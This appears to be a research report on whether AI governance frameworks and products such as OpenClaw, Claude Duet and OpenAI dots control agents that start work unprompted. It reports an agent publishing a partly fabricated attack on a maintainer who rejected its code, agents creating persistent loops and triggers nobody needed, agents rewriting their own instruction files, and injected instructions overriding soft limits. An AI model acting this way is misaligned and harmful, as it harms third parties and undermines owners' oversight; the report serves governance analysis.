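# Do AI governance frameworks control agents that act without being prompted?

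## Acting without a prompt, and what would count as a control on it

An AI agent is a software system in which an AI model, usually a large language model, can use tools, for example to read a mailbox, edit files, run code, send messages or spend money. Most AI systems that people have encountered so far run only on request. *OpenClaw and Ollama in Agentic AI* (Roumeliotis and Sapkota, 2026) describes this pattern in early language models, where a user typed a prompt, the model responded, and the exchange ended unless the user typed another prompt. This report calls any system that works this way a "prompted system". A prompted system can be very capable and can do damage, but it does nothing between requests.

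A proactive agent can begin work when triggered by a timer, an incoming event or a stored instruction, without a person asking at that moment. Its actions are then self-initiated. One common trigger is the heartbeat, which wakes the agent at a fixed interval to check whether anything needs doing. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, Oh, Do and colleagues (2026) similarly define proactivity as anticipatory behaviour "without an explicit request". They say its practical appeal is that otherwise idle computing capacity can do useful work overnight. *Agentic AI*, an article from the industry self-regulation body BBB National Programs, lists approving invoices, refunding purchases and answering email among the jobs a business might leave to agents with "little or no human prompting".

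Governments and standards bodies have published many rules for AI systems. Some of these rules may control whether an agent can start a run without a prompt, or they may all control only what a system does once someone has asked it to work. Finding out requires knowing the different ways a run can start and what would count as a control on a start.

### Four kinds of start

Whenever an agent starts acting, it does so at a particular time and on a particular task. The four kinds of start below differ in how much of the timing or the task a person decided, and are listed from the closest to a human request to the most distant.

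In a **scheduled task**, the user writes an instruction and says when to run it. Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, describes prompts that rerun at an interval, for instance to check on a long software build. This differs from typing the same prompt every hour only in the delay between writing the prompt and running it.

A user can set an agent to run when a condition comes true. Unlike topic triggers, the event triggers described in Microsoft's *Event trigger overview* require no input from a user. The event generates data, which a connector passes to the agent to act on. Microsoft's examples are a table update, a new document and a newly received email. If the trigger is an email, a stranger who writes to the mailbox starts a run and supplies some of the text the agent works from.

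With a **self-set wake-up**, the user supplies the task and the agent chooses when to act. Claude Code offers a loop with dynamically chosen intervals, which Anthropic lists beside the user's own scheduled tasks. *CORAL* (2026), a system in which several agents search for solutions to open-ended problems, gives agents more control over their triggers. Its heartbeats are based on attempts rather than time. By default, an agent reflects after every evaluation and changes direction after five evaluations without improvement, but agents can also set or remove their own heartbeats while they are running. *PersonalAlign* (2026) suggests, as future work, that the agent could derive its trigger conditions from records of the user's past actions, so that no person would write the list of triggers.

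With a **self-set goal**, the agent picks the task. *Knowing Isn't Understanding* (2026) describes systems that take initiative from "internally maintained goals" and decide what to do as well as how to do it. The clearest case comes from AI companions, which people configure as friends or partners. In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) inspected twelve open-source code repositories for companions and assistants and interviewed ten people who had built or modified companions. One interviewee had mentioned in passing her regret about a school she never attended. After a wake-up she had scheduled, her agent searched the school's website without being asked.

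A self-set goal can therefore arrive on a perfectly ordinary clock, which is why it helps to keep the moment and the task apart.

| Kind of start | Who chose the task | What fixed the moment |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled task | A person | A person's timetable |
| Watched event | A person | Something outside, matching a condition a person set |
| Self-set wake-up | A person | The agent |
| Self-set goal | The agent | Anything, including a person's timer |

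### An invoice at 03:00

This report applies every framework to the same example. A small firm gives an agent access to its mailbox and accounts, a heartbeat that activates it every 30 minutes, and a general instruction to keep the paperwork in order. At 03:00 the heartbeat activates the agent, which finds an invoice 40 days overdue and emails the customer, a sole trader, offering a 5% discount. Nobody at the firm asked for a reminder that night or ever mentioned a discount.

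The owner might have wanted exactly this email, or she might have agreed a later date with the customer by telephone the day before. Either way, this is a self-set goal, because the agent chose the task and the timer only set when it ran. If the owner had instead written "every night, remind anyone more than 30 days late and offer 5% off", a scheduled task would have sent the sole trader the same email, word for word.

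In a variant of the example, the same heartbeat triggers the agent, which finds a folder of job applications and ranks the applicants without being asked. It sends no messages outside the firm and moves no money. But the owner may well read only the top of the list, and the applicants at the bottom will never know they were ranked.

### Initiative and autonomy

Initiative concerns who or what starts a run, and autonomy concerns how far the system then works without human supervision. A system can have one with little or none of the other. If the invoice agent starts on its own at 03:00, writes a draft and waits for the owner to approve it, it has initiative but very little autonomy. A coding agent that a developer sets to work at nine in the morning and leaves alone until evening has a great deal of autonomy but no initiative.

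Published scales tend to measure autonomy but not initiative. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They define the user as whoever issues the initial request, and they illustrate all five levels with the same request. A run that nobody requested has no user under this definition, so it is hard to say where it would fall on the scale. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) survey the field's definitions along five dimensions: environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and temporal coherence. These do not include who starts a run. *A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* (2025) does record whether initiative comes from inside or outside the agent, but classifies this under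 autonomy.

This matters for rules as well as definitions. A rule that became stricter as autonomy rose would restrict the draft-and-wait version of the invoice agent only lightly, even though that agent would still start itself throughout the night and go through the firm's mailbox each time.

An agent that exceeds its scope during an assigned task is a different problem. If the owner asks it to reconcile the month's accounts and it also emails a customer whose payment is late, it has overstepped, possibly seriously, but a person started the run and the agent's conduct can be compared with the request. Some safeguards depend on having that request. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Ge, 2026) proposes that a second model examine each risky tool call and block it if it does not fit the original task. In the paper's tests, five language-model judges stopped between 93.0%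 and 98.5% of malicious calls that came from planted instructions or poisoned data. In a heartbeat run, the original task may be only "check whether anything needs doing", and very few tool calls would be inconsistent with that.

### Is a configured agent still prompted?

One could reasonably object to distinguishing prompted from unprompted action. Someone installed the agent, connected the mailbox and switched on the timer. A timer is a delayed prompt, so every run is still a human's action, and the existing rules for people who use tools should be enough. Saying that agents "start themselves" could also give the person who configured one an excuse for what it does.

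Some of the literature on proactive agents supports the sceptic's description of the facts. Ferreira (2026) builds a formal theory of proactive agency in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, but accepts that most current systems start in response to an external request, event, command, schedule or tool result. *A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* similarly reports that most agents in that field become active only after an external trigger.

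The objection seems right for scheduled tasks. The user chose the instructions and the time, so the run carries out the user's decision. The objection also mostly holds for tasks triggered by watched events, although outsiders can sometimes cause those events.

It fits the other two kinds much less well, and Ferreira's definitions show why. He treats something as an instruction only if it comes from an authorised source, tells the agent to act, and calls for action now. On the last condition, he writes that a standing rule "authorizes but does not command". He also distinguishes two uses of a timer or threshold. A thermostat's threshold determines in advance whether, when and how the device acts, while a timer tick that only wakes an agent to assess its situation determines none of these. Ferreira calls the thermostat's behaviour "triggered" and reserves "proactive" for what an agent does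 after its own assessment.

These definitions come from a theoretical paper with no experiments, so a sceptic could reject them. The code that Feng and colleagues read for their companion study is harder to dispute. Across their repositories, code triggers the model after an event such as a heartbeat, an idle period or a long silence from the user, and the model's output determines what happens next. In one add-on, dylan-heartbeat, the model must output a special marker to stay silent, and the program sends any other output to the user's phone without review. Whoever installs it therefore sets up the sending of messages without specifying what any of them will say. The researchers read the code but did not run the systems, so their finding concerns the design, not how often such messages are sent.

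A person did allow the agent to schedule its own wake-ups, as the sceptic can say, but the model's output now determines how many runs there are and when they happen. When the agent sets its own goal, the person has supplied little more than an opportunity. The firm may well have to answer for the 03:00 email, and calling the agent "proactive" should not change that. But being accountable for the email doesn't mean the firm had a chance to prevent it.

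*TopoClaw* (2026) presents a second, more technical form of scepticism. It describes an operating system that periodically wakes agents to inspect pending tasks. Unprompted runs pass through the same security checks as direct user commands, and the paper concludes that proactive actions are "intrinsically safe". Using the same checks for both is sensible engineering, but it does not show that unprompted actions are safe. A user's command indicates that somebody wants the action done now, and the checks do not supply that information. A check on whether the agent may email customers will pass the discount offer at 03:00 as readily as one that the owner dictated.

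### Why frequency matters

Even if each unprompted run were exactly as safe as a prompted one, there would be many more of them. The 30-minute heartbeat in the invoice example is the default in OpenClaw, an open-source agent, according to Ge, and it gives 48 runs a day. If each run has a probability *p* of producing an unwanted act, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one unwanted act in *n* runs is

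1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 1%, the result is about 38% a day for 48 runs and about 5% for a person who prompts a system five times a day. The 1% is an illustrative assumption, not a measurement of any product.

The developer would have to cut the heartbeat agent's error rate per run roughly tenfold, to about 0.1%, to bring its daily risk down to that of the five-prompt user. Alternatively, the owner could leave the model unchanged and restrict the heartbeat to ten working hours a day, which would leave 20 runs and a daily risk of about 18%.

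The independence assumption is doubtful in practice. If the agent has stored a mistaken note about its discount policy, every run that reads the note may go wrong in the same way until someone corrects it. The average would still be about one unwanted act every two days, but the acts would fall on fewer days, with many on each. The calculation also leaves out an advantage of the prompted system, since someone who has just typed a request is usually there to see the result.

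### The eight controls

The eight proactive-operation controls below are controls on whether, when, how often and with what authority an agent may start work itself. The list is meant for comparing frameworks, and no standards body has published it. There may be good reasons for a framework to lack some of these controls.

1. **Permission to start.** Someone decides whether the agent may begin work unasked at all, separately from deciding what it may do on request.
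2. **Limits on triggers.** A rule fixes which timers and events can start a run and who may create new ones. The agent itself counts as a possible creator.
3. **Caps.** The agent can start only so many runs, within certain hours and up to a certain cost.
4. **Tiers of action.** Reading, drafting, asking and acting each need their own permission. An approval gate, where the agent must stop and wait for a person's consent, stands before the acts that matter.
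5. **Expiry.** Standing authority, which is permission given once for later actions that nobody requests individually, lapses after a set time unless a person renews it.
6. **A log of starts.** The record shows what started each run as well as what the agent did in it.
7. **Notice.** The user learns that the agent has acted, and third parties whom it contacts learn that they are dealing with an agent.
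8. **A stop that cancels future wake-ups.** Stopping the agent ends the current run and also removes the runs already waiting.

None of this requires new technology. When Claude Code gained scheduled tasks, The Decoder's *Anthropic turns Claude Code into a background worker with local scheduled tasks* reported a cap of 50 per session and automatic deletion after three days. The limit is now seven days and also applies to loops with dynamically chosen intervals. Users can see a pending wake-up in the task list and cancel it there. *Claude Code*, by the Substack writer rickhigh, adds that pressing Esc between iterations also clears the wake-up and stops the loop. Microsoft's agent-building tool records which actions an event-triggered agent called and why.

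Expiry gets less attention than it deserves. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Always-On Agents* that a stored credential can keep granting access long after the user meant it to lapse. They coded 435 works on agents that carry information between sessions, and found more research on accumulating and retrieving that information than on governing it or giving it up. The owner in the example may have written her general instruction in January, when the firm was chasing every debt, and forgotten it by October.

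Some experimental evidence on tiers of action comes from Oh and colleagues, who use three depths of intervention: prepare, suggest and execute. They tested 23 combinations of model and supporting software in simulated scenarios lasting several days, and found only a weak correlation (0.34) between how well an agent did its tasks and how well it kept to the depth the user preferred. A more capable model is therefore not reliably better at keeping to that depth. In a separate study with 30 people, trust fell sharply after a single intervention at the wrong depth, even when the work was correct. The variant with the job applicants shows a limit of any such scheme, because ranking people looks like drafting and would probably pass a gate that checks only outgoing messages.

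A stop can also fail if it revokes an agent's mandate without shutting the agent down. Ferreira distinguishes revocation, which ends the agent's authority to act for someone, from shutdown, which ends its operation. Different parties can hold these powers. For example, a customer may be able to revoke the mandate while a vendor runs the machine. If the firm withdraws its permission at 03:10 and no one removes the 03:30 wake-up, the agent will run again, and something other than the revocation will have to restrain it.

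It also matters whether a limit is set in code or only in a prompt. Sentient, one of the assistants in the companion study by Feng and colleagues, holds notifications during quiet hours in code. GAIA, another assistant in the study, has a prompt that instructs a background run started by mistake to end without notifying the user, but no code enforces this. Both assistants have a control on paper, but GAIA's works only as long as the model follows the instruction.

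### How the grades work

This report grades each framework on each of the eight controls as *explicit*, *by extension* or *absent*, based on the framework's own wording. The grade is *explicit* if the text names self-initiated action or plainly describes it. For example, a rule that an agent must not begin a task without a person's approval would be explicit on permission to start. The grade is *by extension* if the text never mentions such action but states a general duty broad enough to cover it. A duty to keep records of a system's operation would probably cover a log of starts, even if its drafters had only prompted systems in mind. The grade is *absent* if nothing in the text covers the control.

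A grade measures what a text covers, not its legal force. A voluntary guide can explicitly cover all eight controls without obliging anyone to adopt them, and a binding statute may apply to the 03:00 email only through a general duty.

Many texts use the word "autonomous", which on the definitions above describes how a system works after a run has begun. A clause on autonomous systems therefore gets the grade *explicit* only if it also mentions how the run starts. Otherwise it gets *by extension* at most.

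## OpenClaw: an agent woken by a timer

OpenClaw is an open-source program that people install on their own computer or server to run a language model as a personal assistant. A process called the gateway runs all the time and connects a model of the user's choice to messaging apps, files and tools. OpenClaw's built-in heartbeat, described in the invoice example, can start a run every half hour. Scheduled jobs, incoming messages and webhooks (notifications that other online services send automatically) can also start one, according to United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine*.

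### The heartbeat and its checklist

At each heartbeat the gateway sends the model a short standing prompt. As of May 2026, according to the *Heartbeat* page of OpenClaw's documentation, the prompt instructs the agent to read a file named HEARTBEAT.md if there is one, to follow it strictly, and not to "infer or repeat old tasks from prior chats". If nothing needs attention, the agent replies with a fixed acknowledgement, which the software discards.

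HEARTBEAT.md is a plain text checklist. The user can give each item its own interval, such as every 30 minutes for the inbox and every two hours for the calendar. With a specific checklist, the heartbeat is a scheduled task. When no item is due, or when the file contains only blank lines and headings, OpenClaw skips the run without calling the model. If there is no such file, OpenClaw calls the model anyway and leaves it to choose a task, so the model can then set its own goal.

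The standing prompt used to be broader. In early January, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026), it instructed the agent to "Consider outstanding tasks" and to check up on its human occasionally during the day. That wording gave the invoice agent a general invitation to look for late payers. To do so under the later wording, it would need some basis in the checklist, though the owner's instruction to "keep the paperwork in order" might be enough.

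OpenClaw uses scheduled jobs, which programmers call cron jobs, to run tasks at precise times. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a two-week study of six OpenClaw agents, gives the example "send a morning briefing at 7 AM every day". A scheduled job can run apart from the main conversation, use a different model and deliver its result to a chosen channel.

OpenClaw's owner can change the interval between heartbeats, set it to zero to switch them off, or confine them to certain hours. But by default, heartbeats are on and run day and night. The documentation justifies most of these restrictions on heartbeats by cost or by the nuisance of night-time messages. A run that sends the full conversation history uses about 100,000 tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure and charge for model use), so 48 such runs a day would use 4.8 million.

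By default, OpenClaw runs the heartbeat but doesn't deliver the agent's reply to anyone unless the owner chooses a channel. The agent can still use its tools, because a heartbeat is a full agent turn. An agent with an email tool could presumably write to the sole trader at 03:00 while its owner received nothing. The web interface also hides heartbeat prompts from the chat history, although the underlying transcript can keep them.

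### Limits the model reads and limits the software enforces

An OpenClaw owner sets most behavioural limits in a file called SOUL.md, which describes the agent's persona and has a section headed "Boundaries". OpenClaw inserts the file into the model's instructions at every call, so, as Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* explains, the agent doesn't choose whether to read it.

If the owner of the small firm writes "never offer a customer money off" under Boundaries, the model would receive that sentence at 03:00 and would probably comply. But nothing in the program checks the outgoing email against it. The gateway does enforce active hours. It checks the clock before it calls the model, so the model's output can't cause an extra run. That protection could still fail if the agent has enough access to the computer to change the settings.

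A limit that the model only reads can fail in three ways. Ge calls SOUL.md a "soft constraint" because a well-crafted malicious instruction in an email or web page can override it. The agent can also rewrite the file. Shapira and colleagues report that their agents could modify all their configuration files, including their own operating instructions. Finally, one of OpenClaw's cost-saving options makes heartbeat runs load only HEARTBEAT.md out of these files. Going by the documentation's wording, an owner who turns it on also removes SOUL.md from the runs that nobody requested.

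Ge examined OpenClaw's source code as of 5 March 2026 (version f014e25) and graded it against a four-layer governance architecture that Ge designed.

| Layer | Requirement | What OpenClaw had | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution sandbox | Isolation by the operating system | Docker containers, off by default | Partial |
| Intent verification | Hard-coded checks on tool calls | SOUL.md, which the model interprets | None |
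| Authorisation between agents | Tokens that grant the least privilege needed | Nothing | None |
| Audit log | Records that nobody can alter | A log folder that a compromised agent could overwrite | Partial |

Ge read the code but did not attack a running copy, so the grades show which mechanisms are missing but not how often their absence does harm. They also apply to only one version of a program that changes quickly. In *Defensible Design for OpenClaw*, Li, Li and Li (2026) also call such agents "insecure by default", without measurements of their own. They describe one failure that needs no attacker, in which the agent reads too much into what the user wanted and widens the task. The 5% discount would be an example.

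Even a system with full marks on all four layers would have little control over what starts the agent. Ge's ideal log records every tool call with its arguments, result, time and agent, but not what woke the agent. The intent check is also less practical at night, because it relies on a second model to judge calls, and that model can block harmless ones. Ge calculates that if 1% of calls were malicious, only 22.7% of the calls blocked by the best locally run judge would be malicious. The rest would be false alarms, and the person who could review them would be asleep if the agent ran at 03:00.

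### Six agents that mostly waited

Shapira and colleagues tested how OpenClaw agents behave when people leave them running. They gave each of six agents its own virtual machine, an account on the chat service Discord, access to email and unrestricted use of the command line. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks talking to the agents and trying to make them fail.

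People started most of what the agents did. An agent with a long job, such as setting up an email account, could have written the remaining steps into HEARTBEAT.md and worked through them at successive wake-ups. The researchers were surprised that the agents rarely or never did this and kept asking for detailed instructions. Even Ash, which had been explicitly told to act autonomously, kept asking for them.

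This may be partly because the timers didn't work properly. Scheduled tasks often failed to fire, and for the first few days some agents had no working scheduled jobs. An upgrade on 10 February, during the study, fixed some of the faults. Even after the upgrade, the researchers saw no agent use its timers in this way without explicit instructions, which suggests that the faults were not the only cause.

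On this evidence, an OpenClaw agent of early 2026 behaved mostly like a prompted system run on a timer. I would not assume the same of later models, because the study covers only two models on an early version of the software and was designed to find vulnerabilities, not to estimate rates. A model more inclined to plan ahead could fill its own checklist even if the owner left the default settings unchanged.

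The agents created new triggers much more readily when a request seemed to call for them. Someone who was not Ash's owner asked Ash to put a timestamp in HEARTBEAT.md and watch for the file going stale. Ash started two endlessly looping background scripts and said the setup was complete. In another test, a non-owner told Ash and a second agent, Flux, to respond to each other's messages. The exchange lasted at least nine days, and the two agents designed a coordination protocol that nobody had asked for. Flux also created a scheduled job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash.

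Each of these loops began with a person's request but continued after the request no longer served any purpose. The relevant controls are expiry and limits on triggers, since a stranger could get permanent triggers created on the owner's machine. Cost might not have alerted anyone, because the nine-day conversation had used about 60,000 tokens when the researchers wrote it up. That is less than a single heartbeat uses with the full conversation history, if the two figures are comparable.

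Ash also showed, on a small scale, why a stop has to be in the software. Under pressure from a researcher whose name it had published, it announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding. It then replied to the next person who addressed it, because it could not mute the channel or halt its own processing.

### The rejected contribution

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who had rejected its code. Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free charting library for the Python programming language, which he says has about 130 million downloads a month. Much of the evidence comes from *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his own site.

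The agent used the name MJ Rathbun on GitHub, a site where developers share and review code. The account dates from 31 January, according to Longterm Wiki, and its profile described the agent as searching scientific and engineering projects for small bugs and features to work on. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted at the time that it had submitted a minor performance improvement to matplotlib for an issue labelled "Good first issue". Shambaugh closed the submission under a policy requiring human contribution, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*.

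The agent responded with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words. According to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*, the agent had gone through Shambaugh's earlier contributions and used them to portray him as a hypocrite. The post also brought up his personal projects and presented the rejection as discrimination. Shambaugh has said some of its details were fabricated or misleading. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, dates the incident to 11 February.

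Shambaugh plotted the account's public activity and found that the agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. The attack appeared eight hours into that stretch. He considers this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously, and a person is unlikely to have typed commands at that rhythm for so long. But the pattern is much stronger evidence about the timing than about whether the operator asked for the attack. As Shambaugh accepts, an agent with standing instructions to retaliate against anyone who got in its way would have produced the same pattern.

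The agent's own account is of little help. It wrote in a comment that guidance not to "waste tokens arguing" had come only after the incident, but it also claimed to have deployed itself. Shambaugh found the comment confused and advised against relying on it.

The operator then came forward anonymously. FeedBagel's *Anonymous User's Two-Week Experience with OpenClaw AI Agent MJ Rathbun* reproduces lines in which the operator acknowledges setting up the agent and promises to describe "what I did and didn't do" over about two weeks. In second-hand quotations from its starting instructions, the agent is told not to stand down. If the quotations are accurate, the operator had set a combative tone in advance, which falls short of ordering an attack on a particular person.

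Any of this is now hard to check. Shambaugh asked for the history of the agent's SOUL.md file, which would have shown what the operator wrote and what the agent changed. The operator instead deleted the agent's virtual machine and server, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026). The agent also switched between models from several providers, so no single company had a full record of what it did.

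The first-hand accounts therefore establish that a person set up the agent, and its profile shows a general assignment to find and fix code. They make it likely that nobody was at the keyboard when the post went out. They don't show whether the idea of attacking Shambaugh came from the agent or from an instruction, or what triggered the run. The closed submission may have started the run directly, or a timer may have woken the agent, which then found the submission closed. A log of starts that neither agent nor operator could erase would have shown what triggered the run and helped establish where the idea came from. If publication had required approval, the operator would have been shown the post first in any of these cases.

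### Do the same checks make unprompted runs safe?

*TopoClaw*, a separate agent system from the phone maker OPPO, rests its case for unprompted action on checks that the software enforces. Its developers consider unprompted runs "intrinsically safe" because they pass the same checks as a user's commands. There are four of these:

- Each device tests an action against its own policies before carrying it out, even if the central system has already approved it.
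- When someone other than the owner makes a request, the agent may use only the permissions that both the owner's grant and the requester have.
- The agent can write only inside a designated workspace.
- A scan of pending commands blocks dangerous ones and attempts to gain extra privileges.

These improve on a sentence in SOUL.md, because an agent that had to pass them would find it much harder to wreck the owner's computer. But they cover the eight proactive-operation controls only thinly.

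| Control | Do the four checks cover it? |
|---|---|
| Permission to start | No. The checks begin once the agent, already awake, proposes an action. |
| Limits on triggers | No. The design recognises scheduled jobs as a source of actions but sets no rule on who may create them. |
| Caps | No. Each action gets its own verdict, however many came before. |
| Tiers of action | Partly. The checks separate allowed from forbidden actions, but do not require the agent to wait for consent. |
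| Expiry | No. The owner's grant has no end date. |
| Log of starts | No. A separate log records events in order, with no stated entry for the trigger. |
| Notice | No. A separate mechanism attaches the owner's and agent's identities to messages within the system. |
| A stop that cancels future wake-ups | No. The sandbox halts a forbidden write, and nothing ties that halt to the next wake-up. |

The second check shows the difficulty most clearly. *TopoClaw* expresses it as an intersection of two sets of permissions:

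*P*(effective) = *P*(owner's grant) ∩ *P*(requester)

If a colleague with few permissions asks the agent for something, the intersection is small and the agent can do little. A heartbeat run has no requester, and the paper does not define the second term for that case. If the system treats the run like a command from the owner, the intersection is the owner's entire grant, and the agent has more authority than it would if the colleague had made a request.

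These checks would not protect the job applicants in the variant of the invoice example either. The agent reads a folder it has permission to read and saves a ranking inside its workspace. It runs no dangerous command, and no outsider has made a request, so it passes all four checks.

*TopoClaw* describes policies that take context into account, which might include the hour and what triggered the run. The architecture seems like it would let a developer write a policy that stops timer-started runs from emailing customers, but the paper specifies no such rule. Its argument for safety depends on treating timer-started and user-prompted runs alike, and it reports no test of that claim.

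The claim would hold for an agent if all its permitted actions were harmless, no matter how often it took them or who wanted them. That might be true of an agent confined to a scratch folder, but it isn't true of one that can email customers.

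## Claude Duet, dots and Muse: controls set by the developer

Subscribers to a commercial agent mostly have to accept the limits the company chose, whereas an OpenClaw owner can rewrite the file that holds the agent's limits or switch the heartbeat off. In 2026, several large AI companies began offering commercial agents to people who would never edit a configuration file.

In September 2025, OpenAI took an early step toward agents that act without being prompted with ChatGPT Pulse, which researched topics for the user overnight and delivered the results in the morning. Meta released its personal agent, Muse, in the United States on 8 September 2026. Ten days later, Muse passed ChatGPT to top the US App Store's chart of free apps, according to the Japanese site Mynavi News. OpenAI followed in late September with dots, which OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026)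 calls "always-on agents". Anthropic opened a research preview of Claude Duet on 21 October, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). Only US subscribers to two of Anthropic's paid plans can join, through a waiting list.

Duet is the closest of these to the invoice agent, because Anthropic aims it at professionals and owners of small businesses.

### Duet against the eight controls

Duet runs on a virtual computer in the cloud, so it keeps working when the user's phone and laptop are off. It sends a briefing each morning, checks the connected accounts every few hours and messages the user when it decides that something needs a decision. In an example from the Austrian site News.at, Duet told an estate agent, without being asked, that a viewing was in her calendar on the wrong day. Anthropic's timer determined when Duet ran, but Duet chose what to raise, so this was a self-set goal.

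The table draws on News.at and Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026), which reports on a safety post that Anthropic published after the launch. "Software" means that, according to Anthropic, something other than the model's judgement enforces the limit.

| Control | What Duet has | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to start | A separate app that the user chooses to install | User's choice |
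| Limits on triggers | Checks every few hours and a morning briefing | Anthropic's schedule |
| Caps | Background checks count against the plan's usage limit | Software |
| Tiers of action | Duet reads and drafts alone, asks before some actions and may never take others | Software for the approvals |
| Expiry | No end date described; connections last until the user removes them | User's action |
| Log of starts | A task list of past and current work, with no stated entry for the trigger | Software |
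| Notice | Messages to the user, who can set their subject and frequency; no notice to recipients described | User's setting and the model's judgement |
| A stop that cancels future wake-ups | The user can redirect a task or disconnect an app; no way to cancel future checks described | User's action |

Apps that the user has already connected to Claude carry over to Duet, so installing this separate app is a less clear permission to start than it seems. The owner of the small firm may have connected her mailbox in the spring so that Claude could find an old email when she asked. Once she installs Duet, the same connection lets an agent read her mailbox every few hours. Disconnecting the mailbox stops new access in both services, so she apparently can't allow access on request but refuse it in the background.

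In Engadget's *Claude Duet is Anthropic's answer to Meta Muse and OpenAI Dots*, Anthropic explains the interval by saying that "checking nonstop would use up your plan's limits much faster". If "every few hours" means every three, Duet makes eight checks a day, against 48 for OpenClaw's default heartbeat. At the illustrative error rate of 1% per run, the daily chance of at least one unwanted act is about 8% for Duet and 38% for OpenClaw, before counting any approval gate. This reduction in risk depends on a pricing decision. If computing became cheaper, the stated reason for the interval would weaken, but the risk per check would stay the same.

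Users' own settings determine what Duet writes about and how often, but a user who asks for one message a day still has an agent reading her accounts between messages.

The missing expiry is a little surprising, since Anthropic already deletes scheduled tasks in Claude Code after seven days. Disconnecting an app also does not erase what Duet has retained from it. To erase that, the user has to delete the history or reset the memory.

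### Where the invoice stops

Duet could complete most of the steps leading to the 03:00 email. It can identify unpaid invoices through QuickBooks or Stripe, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Duet AI agent to manage work in the background*, and draft the reminder. The published rules would not stop it from including a 5% discount in the draft.

Under the terms Anthropic gave at launch, Duet shows the owner a card with the proposed action, recipient and content, and waits for her approval before sending the email. She finds the card when she wakes up. If she has already agreed a later date by telephone, she can reject the draft. Anthropic says the card sits outside the model, so a malicious instruction in an email cannot bypass her approval. That makes it a much firmer limit than a sentence in OpenClaw's SOUL.md.

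The published descriptions differ on how much the card covers. ETV Bharat's *Claude Duet* (2026) quotes Anthropic at launch saying Duet is "designed to ask before it sends a message". Help Net Security's account of the later safety post says the requirement applies to "potentially sensitive messages". The difference may be only phrasing. If it is real, something has to decide which messages are sensitive, and a polite payment reminder could look routine even though it gives away part of the bill. The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic’s personal AI agent* reports that a classifier, an automated filter Anthropic also uses in Claude Code, clears the actions that do not go to the user.

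A separate automated check assesses whether each action matches the user's intent. Like Ge's second model, it has little evidence of that intent when nobody requested the run, presumably only the owner's general instruction and whatever Duet remembers about her.

The card also works only if she reads it. Anthropic calls approval fatigue "a serious issue" because people who get too many requests learn to tap through them. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026), Anthropic's own figures from Claude Code show that developers approved 97% of permission requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and the automated classifier caught 89%.

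Anthropic ran that experiment while preparing to replace most manual approvals with the classifier, so it had an interest in the result. A business owner can also judge an email to her own customer better than a tester can judge an unfamiliar computer command. Still, if a dozen cards are waiting for her at breakfast, she could easily miss the discount, which takes up one line on one card.

Trading securities, moving money between bank accounts and accessing someone else's account remain off limits even with the user's approval. Approval fatigue cannot weaken these limits because the user is never asked to approve such actions. Payments are allowed, but Duet must ask every time, so the user cannot give a standing approval. A purchase through Link, the digital wallet of the payment company Stripe, also needs a second approval from Link.

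None of these controls protect the job applicants. Duet needs no approval to read or draft, so it could produce a ranked list of the applicants overnight.

Anthropic also admits that Duet can misread a conversation or misjudge how urgent something is, as NDTV Profit's *What Is Claude Duet?* and several other launch reports note. An approval gate can't correct such an error if it leads Duet to propose nothing. If the sole trader writes that he will close his business on Friday and Duet treats the message as routine, the owner sees no card. Duet can also miss a message that arrives between two checks, so the longer interval that reduces unwanted acts makes this failure more likely.

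### A stricter rule for unprompted work

Duet's background routines follow the same rules as its other work, but OpenAI sets separate limits on what dots do unprompted. The help page quoted in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* describes "proactive research", in which a dot looks for useful updates before the user makes a request. The dot can read permitted sources and save private notes, but its research tools cannot directly send messages, change content through plugins, or control a browser or computer. Users can write Custom Rules that loosen or tighten what a dot may do alone, but neither those rules nor the dot can lift the limits on proactive research.

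This fully counts as a control on self-initiated action, because the agent's permissions depend on whether anyone asked it to act. *TopoClaw* relies on the same checks for every run, but OpenAI evidently thought unprompted runs needed narrower permissions. A governance framework that contained this rule would be explicit on tiers of action.

A dot in proactive research could therefore read the overdue invoice at 03:00 and note it, but could not email the customer. What happens after the research is less clear. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* recounts OpenAI's example of a tester who had forgotten to bill a publication for an article. The dot noticed, prepared the invoice and sent it after the tester approved. Research can thus lead to action, which falls under the ordinary rules that the user can loosen. If the owner had written a Custom Rule allowing reminders without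 approval, the read-only limit might only delay the 03:00 email until the dot moved from research to action.

The limit doesn't help the job applicants much either. A dot could read the folder and save a private note on who looked strongest. Users cannot currently view or edit a dot's individual memories, so if the note is stored as one, the owner could get advice based on a ranking she has never seen.

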